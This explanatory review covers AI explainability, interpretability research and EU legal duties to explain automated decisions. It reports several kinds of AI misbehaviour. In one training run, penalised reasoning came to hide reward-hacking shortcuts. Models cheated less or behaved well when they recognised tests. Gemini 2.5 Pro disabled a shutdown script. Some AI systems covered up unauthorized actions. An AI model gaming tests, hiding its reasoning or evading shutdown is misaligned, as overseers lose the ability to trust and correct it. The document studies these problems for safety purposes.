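Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested whether writing out steps changes the computation that leads to an answer. They gave school mathematics problems to two small language models, with and without a request to reason step by step, then copied a few internal features from the runs with reasoning into the runs without it. This significantly raised the probability of the answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the model with 70 million. The request to reason therefore seems to have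 changed the larger model's computation in a way that mattered for the answer. This is some evidence that the steps are more than decoration, but it does not establish that each written step describes what the model did.

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could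 not reach the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion.

A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. A bank could unintentionally cause the same problem by training a model to write reasons that its compliance staff approved of. The model might stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them.

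After the penalty, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. This makes it valuable for oversight, because an engineer who reads about a shortcut has good reason to investigate, and she needs to catch only some of them to discover that the training has gone wrong. The same reasoning would serve a refused applicant badly, because she needs to know whether it left out anything that counted against her, and a factor's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part.

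### Whether a partly false explanation can satisfy a duty

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, find that under some theories of fair procedure, explanations valued for their own sake need not be as accurate as those used to find errors. They consider AI tools that assist judges, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. If an explanation is meant to help find errors, a false one is useless, because the defendant will challenge factors that hardly affected the prediction. But if the aim is to treat her as a rational person who can take part in her own trial, a plausible approximation may be enough, since it gives her reasons to discuss.

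The argument for accepting approximations relies on a comparison with legal appeals, which Babic and colleagues also make. On appeal, the parties dispute the judge's written reasons, not whatever else influenced her. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite Zerilli and colleagues' view that demanding more of a machine would be a double standard. They add that, on Meyerson and Mackenzie's relational account, an authority can convey trustworthiness without being completely honest, as long as people feel that it cares about them and wants to be fair.

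The comparison with judges leaves out what happens when a stated reason turns out to be bad. If an appeal court rejects the reasons in a judgment, it can overturn the verdict. If a defendant refutes the reason that a post hoc method gave for her risk score, the score stays the same because it never depended on that reason, so she has joined a discussion without taking part in the decision. A judge could avoid this by giving her own reasons for the verdict, as Buijsman recommends for decisions made with opaque systems. That would satisfy the duty to give reasons, but it would truthfully explain the judge's decision rather than the risk score.

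Metikoš and van Domselaar also reject the conclusion that approximations are enough. They warn that a court could give a defendant a friendly, understandable explanation that describes an unbiased system when the real one profiled people by ethnicity. They argue that litigants should get faithful explanations of how a system affected their own cases, even if courts sometimes have to use a less accurate system to provide them. The EU's highest court has held that the main purpose of a right to explanation is to let people contest decisions, and a false explanation probably would not serve that purpose.

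Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and doubt that machine-generated explanations should be given to the public at all. They write that giving reasons in law serves to improve decisions, protect due process, respect the people involved, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Reasons improve decisions largely because people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. An explanation generated after a model's output cannot have that effect. They conclude that such explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous if they make people accept decisions they ought to challenge. This is a good objection to sending applicants reasons that nobody has checked, but a weaker one to publishing an institution's general rule, as Vredenburgh proposes, because officials have to defend that rule themselves.

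However, any explanation that an applicant can use has to leave something out. A reasonable test of whether a simplification is acceptable is whether she would go wrong by relying on it for her purpose. In the points example, the lender could tell the applicant that it refused her mainly because of missed payments. This leaves out three factors but doesn't mislead her about what counted against her. Mentioning only her time in the job would mislead her, even though every word would be true. The 400 applicants whom the decision tree would have approved fare worst, because any reasons the bank took from the tree would be reasons to approve them, when in fact they were refused.

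A bank that is unsure whether an explanation is accurate could say so. It might tell an applicant that her debts probably mattered most, but that the method behind this estimate is wrong for about one refused applicant in five. She could then plan cautiously or ask for a person to review her case. An honest letter like this may be all she can fairly expect for a small loan. But when a decision affects her home or liberty, a one-in-five chance of a false explanation is a strong reason to use a model that people can read.

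The two views lead to different judgments of a false explanation that happens to work. Suppose the bank blames an applicant's debts when the model actually responded to the number of credit accounts she had open. She pays off the debts, closes the accounts at the same time, and gets the loan the following year. If the explanation was only a means of helping her qualify, she has little to complain about, although the next applicant may pay off his debts, keep his accounts open and be rejected again. But if the bank owed her an understanding of what had happened to her, as Rubel, Castro and Pham believe, it still owes her one even though she got the loan.

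## How AI safety researchers use interpretability

Safety researchers at AI companies want to find out whether a model is dangerous before the company releases it, or why it misbehaved afterwards. They rarely need to explain a model's decision to the person it affects. Their work puts the oversight view into practice, and on that view an explanation has to be judged against every other way of finding the same faults.

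### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the safety case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that developers grow a model more than they design it. They choose the data and the general architecture, but training produces the mechanism and could produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Talking to the model is an unreliable way to find such a tendency, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists.

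He hopes to build the equivalent of an MRI scanner for AI models. A doctor scans a patient to find a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. Developers would similarly scan a model for bad goals, retrain it, and scan it again to check that the training had removed the problem and not just hidden it. They might also find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, or block the tricks people use to get around its safeguards.

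This argument answers one of the best objections to demanding explanations, which is that Cheon's pill needs no explanation once trials have shown that it works. A pill has the same effect inside and outside a trial, but a model can respond to signs that researchers are testing it. In November 2026 the researcher peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

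These results are tentative, and they come from one artificial task with an unusually blatant hint. If they hold more widely, a clean test record is poor evidence of how a model will behave in use. But changing the prompt was enough to reveal the difference, without looking inside the model. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust simple test scores, but only an indirect reason to invest in interpretability.

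Amodei also notes that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, so lenders cannot use models that nobody understands. He presents this mainly as a barrier to adoption, and says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that require explanations. But a scan that reliably detected deception would not necessarily show why a lender had turned down a borrower.

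Amodei ends his essay by saying that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform our lives. This sounds like Rubel, Castro and Pham's view that people are owed understanding, but Amodei gives no separate argument for it, and most of his other reasons would no longer apply if a model were certain never to do harm. One exception is his suggestion that interpretability could help people judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights, since a model's perfect record at work would not settle that question.

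### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can only score a method for finding a model's hidden goal if somebody already knows what the goal is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model, and three discovered it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. According to Amodei, some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

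The audit is good evidence that investigators need more than conversation with a model, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praises the exercise but points out that a small share of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

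*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for describing a language model's activations in ordinary English. Activations are the numbers that make up the model's internal state at any moment. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe these numbers and a second copy to recover them from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool did better than the comparison methods and could succeed even without that model's training data.

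The training rewards a description if the second copy can recover the numbers from it, but does not directly reward it for being true. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal state led to a given description, so the tool may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. That flaw would make the descriptions unusable in a letter to a refused applicant, but an auditor can still use them if she treats each one as a lead and confirms it in some other way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their case studies.

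### Checks before release

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model. Interpretability first made a large difference to this testing in 2025. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour had found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. They subtracted this pattern while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Researchers call a pattern that they add or subtract in this way a steering vector.

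Google DeepMind regards this as a model for the field, because people who knew how to alter a network's internals partly repaired a standard test that had stopped working. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the network. The main doubt about the result is that the subtracted pattern might have included something connected with bad behaviour as well as with recognising tests. Subtracting the pattern would then have caused some of the misconduct it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely here but says researchers need to check for it.

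Anthropic used the English descriptions of activations in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company scored this tendency systematically. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the internal evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and acting accordingly. A score of 6 or more required a link to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the model's system card as reporting that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

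Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Readers learn that the tests deserve less trust, but not how much worse the model might behave outside them. The complaint is fair, since the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 produced roughly this kind of estimate.

Reading what a model writes as it reasons is a much easier way to supervise it than inspecting its activations, but this method may be becoming less effective. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, tools that inspect activations will become more valuable on the oversight view even if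 they do not improve, because written reasoning will become less useful for supervision.

### When simpler methods do better

For several years, many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that describes a network's activations as a short list of "features" from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

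Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a short list of features, and then tested them on practical tasks. One task was detecting harmful requests. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of activations. This expectation was largely wrong, and the probes did better. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget dangerous information. Before these tests, the team had judged progress by how accurately the tools reconstructed activations, but a smaller reconstruction error did not show what the tools were useful for.

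The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. They can therefore be worth having even when a probe performs better. Researchers need examples of something to train a probe to find it, and they may have no examples of a goal that nobody suspects.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority,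 the model always complied, which confirmed the explanation. Anyone who values interpretability only for oversight should be pleased with that result, even though it required no insight into the network's computations.

### The dispute over priorities

Experiences like these led the DeepMind team to give up its main ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now aims to help ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, turns out well. The team asks researchers to choose an intermediate goal that would contribute to this, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. They should then find a proxy task, meaning something they can measure on today's models that would convince them they had made progress. They should try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.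 The team still lets people explore out of curiosity, but usually wants them to look for a proxy task after about two weeks and move on if they can't find one.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators need to find out what caused this behaviour and explain it to the public. This work also serves people outside the company, and it partly overlaps with the work needed to meet Lazar's publicity requirement.

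Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, gives the best-known defence of the older ambition of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares such understanding to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Programmers without one add lines that print intermediate values, rerun the program, and guess. They learn little from each attempt and may not notice that they started from a false assumption. Gao expects a debugger for neural networks to be most useful where two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either honest or pretending to be.

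His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't predict when it will stop working. Understanding the method gives them a better chance of noticing that a new design has removed the conditions it depends on. This is a serious objection to relying on proxy tasks, which by definition use current models.

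Gao also says his approach has a way to measure progress. Researchers can isolate the part of a network, called a circuit, that they think is responsible for a behaviour, replace everything else with average values, and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trains special models to be easy to understand, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone can simplify an existing commercial model to the same degree. Gao says every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

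One reader replied to Gao's post by questioning whether complete understanding is possible. A large model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that made the answer wrong. If Gao's supporters would accept an explanation that is much more reliable than the alternatives but not certain, their position is closer to the DeepMind team's than the word "ambitious" implies.

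Both sides of this argument value understanding as a means to safety, but they disagree about how soon it has to be useful and how much of it people need. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has reason to fund tools that already work, while someone who expects it in twenty years has time to fund research on small models, if she thinks the findings will carry over to large ones.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different worry about the DeepMind approach. Studying activations takes more work than studying behaviour, yet proxy tasks compare the two on results alone. The projects that survive will be those that get better results than studying behaviour does, which may not be the ones that taught people the most. This risk is real if every proxy task is about changing a model's behaviour, but smaller if researchers also accept tasks that test understanding, as Google DeepMind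 does. For instance, a researcher can validate an explanation by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

### Curiosity as a reason

David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, responded to the DeepMind post with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which defends science for its own sake. He divides his group's work into three kinds. The first tries to detect gaps between a model's output and its internal knowledge, as a lie detector would. The second tries to make people more knowledgeable, for example by teaching them things that AI systems have learned but no human knew. The third investigates what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that researchers can take apart a second example of intelligence. He considers the second kind the most important but devotes most of his essay to the third.

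Bau's main example is Galileo, who in 1609 showed Venetian senators that they could see distant ships through his telescope. They doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau concludes that researchers should pursue the deep questions about AI even without a practical reason to answer them.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected example supports curiosity guided by an important question, so it conflicts less with the DeepMind team's view than it first appears. The team also says some researchers should do basic science, but suspects too many already do because they enjoy it.

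Some researchers who replied to the DeepMind post went further and argued that people can almost never predict what an important discovery will be good for. Darwin, for example, could not have said in advance how evolution would change the world. One problem with this argument is that people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. Another, raised in the same discussion, is that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI powerful, and so helped create the danger. A safety researcher can therefore support open-ended work as a gamble on useful discoveries, but she should ask which discoveries it is likely to produce.

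If understanding is worth having for its own sake, as Bau believes, then interpretability has intrinsic value. It doesn't follow that anyone is owed an explanation. A public funder might pay for research on how networks represent meaning, as it pays for astronomy, but a bank doesn't wrong its applicants by declining to do that research. The explanation a bank does owe them may have little scientific interest. Knowing that Robodebt averaged people's incomes didn't help anyone understand intelligence, but the people who received false debts urgently needed to know it.

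A scientist can study any model she can access, publish her results for other specialists, and regard the work as complete. But an applicant needs to know about the particular system that assessed her, and she has a claim against the institution that used it. Bau's second kind of research is closer to the applicant's interests because it aims to keep people able to understand a world run partly by AI. This aim resembles the argument from actualization, which holds that people need to keep exercising their own judgement. However, the research concerns what humanity knows in general, so it could succeed even if individual applicants learned nothing about their refusals.

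### Doubts about the whole approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field has delivered little for the effort put into it. They consider large neural networks complex systems, like the weather or an economy, whose behaviour nobody can work out by adding up what each part does. In their view, any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what matters. They favour studying higher-level patterns, such as directions in a model's activations that correspond to honesty, without first explaining the individual parts.

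The steering of Sonnet 4.5 fits their recommendation fairly well, because it used one broad pattern and sparse autoencoders had not yielded a better one. So someone sceptical of explaining networks from the bottom up can still support looking inside them. The remaining disagreement is over which level to study.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford University, defends the field with examples of its practical benefits. In 2013, two researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of a copying mechanism in language models helped others design improved architectures. These examples counter the complaint that interpretability has led to nothing, but safety researchers have less reason to welcome them because each advance made AI more capable. If such insights speed up the development of dangerous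 systems more than they help people control those systems, someone who values interpretability only for safety should consider the insights harmful.

### Whether neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

One argument for giving up on complete understanding is that individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, make little sense. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of neurons in language models were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

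Cammarata challenged this belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, with weaker tools and an older model.

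Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle arises because neurons come to respond to additional, related cases during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity researchers count and on what they regard as a single function, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

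In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied both what activates a model's neurons and what the neurons contribute to its output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

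A model can be hard to understand as a whole even if its individual parts are readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that they could switch off about 92% of the neurons they tested in one model with little effect on its predictions. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would take nearly 80 hours to examine the neurons that the largest model needs for a single token.

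AI agents could do that reading, but people would then depend on the agents' summaries. The neuron findings therefore weaken the argument that the parts are meaningless more than they weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that the whole is too complex. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that the field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in models that do not exist yet. A label that describes a neuron well on ordinary text may be wrong in the unusual situations that safety researchers care about most.

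The first practical results are modest but useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons can also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and to help auditors find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model through extra training. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who looked only at the models' low scores on a cybersecurity quiz would have thought the training had worked. Amodei wanted his scanner to perform checks like Shone and Dunlap's.

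### What each view would pay for

The views differ most on what would count as doing enough. The table includes both the positions in the research dispute and the wider views on why explanation matters.

| View | What it would fund | For whom | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, pragmatic | Tools that beat simpler methods on tasks tied to safety | Auditors and engineers | When cheaper methods catch the same faults |
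| Oversight, ambitious | Complete accounts of small models, then larger ones | Future safety researchers | If the findings fail to carry over to new models |
| Oversight, sceptical of small parts | Behavioural tests and the study of broad internal patterns | Auditors and engineers | It would already stop most work on individual parts |
| Science for its own sake | Research on thinking, belief and meaning in networks | Anyone who wants to know | When researchers have answered the questions |
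| Decision-subject | Short, accurate rules, with advisers and appeals | Applicants, patients, claimants | When people can plan, contest mistakes and influence rules |
| Legitimacy | Public records, independent audits, accounts of a system's aims | The political community | When citizens can tell whether institutions use power rightfully |
| Intrinsic | True accounts of important decisions that people can follow | Each person affected | Never merely because results are good |

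The needs in these rows only partly compete for the same money. A company's safety team would not otherwise spend its budget on welfare caseworkers, and a government that hires caseworkers does not slow down research on activations. But it would be a mistake to count spending in one row as meeting a need in another. For example, an excellent interpretability laboratory at a bank's supplier does not by itself give a refused applicant an explanation.

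The views also overlap in places. A method that reliably showed whether a model used race or postcode would help an engineer remove the fault, an auditor report it and an applicant contest it, so supporters of several views could fund it together.

### When an instrumental researcher should give up

Someone who values interpretability only for safety should be able to say what would make her abandon it. It isn't enough that a simpler method finds more faults, because interpretability may still find some that the simpler method misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors examine 100 models, each with one planted fault. Behavioural tests find 80 of the faults, and a method that reads activations finds 60. If those 60 are all among the 80, the second method adds nothing and the auditors can drop it. But if 12 of the 60 are faults that the behavioural tests missed, using both methods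 cuts the number of missed faults from 20 to 8.

She should therefore give up if, in repeated blind audits, internal methods rarely found serious faults missed by methods that need fewer resources. The audits would have to include models that behave well whenever they detect a test, because internal methods are supposed to have an advantage there. They should also count false alarms, since a tool that flags every model would never miss a fault. No published benchmark yet provides such a record. The results with Sonnet 4.5 and with English descriptions of activations suggest that internal methods add something, but faults planted by researchers may be easier to find than accidental ones.

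Researchers would also have reason to stop if models learned to evade the tools. A reply to Gao's post warns that using an interpretability signal in training puts pressure on the model to hide whatever sets off the signal. Something similar happened to written reasoning in the Google training run that penalised shortcuts. Developers can delay the problem by using the signal only to check the finished model. If readings became misleading even then, the tools would be worse than useless, because a clean scan would lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

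Finally, she might find a better use for the money. For example, stricter limits on what models can do without permission could reduce the harm from a bad goal even if nobody detected it. Google DeepMind already describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and a wholly instrumental researcher should think of all interpretability work that way. But she would have reason to keep a small team even after the evidence turned against interpretability. People take years to become good at this work, and the tests that had made it seem unnecessary could fail on a new generation of models.

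## What courts and legislators have required

Legislators rarely say whether they consider an explanation valuable in itself, but the duties they impose offer clues. A law might require banks to explain why a model refused someone a loan. If the law were meant only to catch errors, it could exempt banks whose models make none, and could send the explanation to an inspector instead of the applicant. A law meant to show the applicant respect would give her the explanation even if she had no way to challenge the refusal. These clues can mislead, because legislators often make a duty unconditional for practical reasons. For example, nobody can tell in advance which buildings will burn, so smoke alarm laws also cover buildings that never will.

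### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that computers make alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

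Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that legislators left it out of the articles deliberately, since an earlier draft had listed an explanation among the binding safeguards. They also pointed out that companies must provide the same "meaningful information" when they collect someone's data, before they have made any decision about that person. On their reading, a bank had to describe in general how its system worked, but not why it had refused a particular applicant.

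Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. A loan applicant who knows only how the lending model works in general can do little to contest a refusal. Both readings fitted the text, and the question stayed open until a dispute about a phone contract reached the EU's highest court.

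### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unlikely to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK little more than that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this explanation was insufficient.

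The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling in CK's favor, decided that the agency had already met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check these answers, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

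The score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but its actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the GDPR required.

The agency could not excuse itself by saying that the phone company had made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without that ruling, a credit agency could claim that it only calculates scores, and its client could claim not to know how they are calculated.

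On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and the result it reached about them. The company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data. The Court saw the right's main purpose as letting people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

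The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because people could not readily understand either. A system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. In practice, a bank whose model nobody can explain must find a faithful way to describe its decisions or stop automating them.

The words "actually applied" also rule out the friendly but false explanation that Metikoš and van Domselaar worried about. The Court said that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one.

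Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

Under this reasoning, a bank whose scores had always been accurate would still owe the applicant an explanation, and she would not have to show that she had grounds to challenge the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also covers decisions authorised by a specific law. Article 22 leaves the safeguards for those decisions to that law and does not itself guarantee a right to contest them. The duty to explain is therefore wider than its main purpose requires. This fits well with Vredenburgh's argument, since she thinks people have a firm right to explanations but that explanations are valuable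 only as a means. It gives little support to the view that explanations are valuable in themselves, because the Court never suggested that an explanation would be worth having if nobody could use it.

### What the ruling leaves unsolved

CK has a right to a true explanation but may have no way of telling whether she has received one. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her check, but the Court did not say that the agency had to give it to her. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still can't directly obtain the weights agencies give to different data. An authority or a court may see them first and decide whether to pass them on. Relying on officials can fail, as it did in Vienna, where they accepted an inadequate answer on CK's behalf.

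The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true but omit the main reason for a refusal, so she might contest the wrong thing. The Court did not require judges to accept it as sufficient, and those who take seriously a person's ability to contest decisions should also ask for the main reasons.

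A company can still avoid Article 22 if a person really makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling covers a clerk who merely repeats the score, but not a loan officer who considers it alongside other evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because an officer who agrees with the score 95% of the time may be deferring to it, or may have checked each file and found that the model was usually right.

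### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, entitles people to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, even if a person made the final decision. An annex lists these systems, including many used in lending, hiring, education, welfare and policing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

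The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It does not have to describe how the model calculated its output. A bank might comply by saying that a low score led to a manual review, and that the officer refused the loan because of recent missed payments. This is close to Buijsman's proposal for decisions made with opaque systems. But if the officer refused only because of the score, the applicant would learn little unless the bank also explained what had led to the score.

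Article 86 has no exemption for accurate systems and does not require that the person be able to challenge the decision. But the Act's preamble says the explanation should help people exercise their rights, so legislators probably also saw it as a means.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set for most of its rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU in July 2026, postponed the main duties for the systems listed in the annex until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not move.

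A bank would still have good arguments against an applicant who relied on Article 86 today, so depending on it would be unwise until a court settles whether it applies yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the annex's systems as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, and would exclude many older systems after that. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that obligations for the annex's systems start on 2 December 2027, but not whether this includes Article 86.

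The delay also postpones the duty of suppliers of high-risk systems to give their customers the information they need to interpret the outputs. If Article 86 applies now, a bank could owe an applicant an explanation before its supplier has to give the bank the information needed to provide one.

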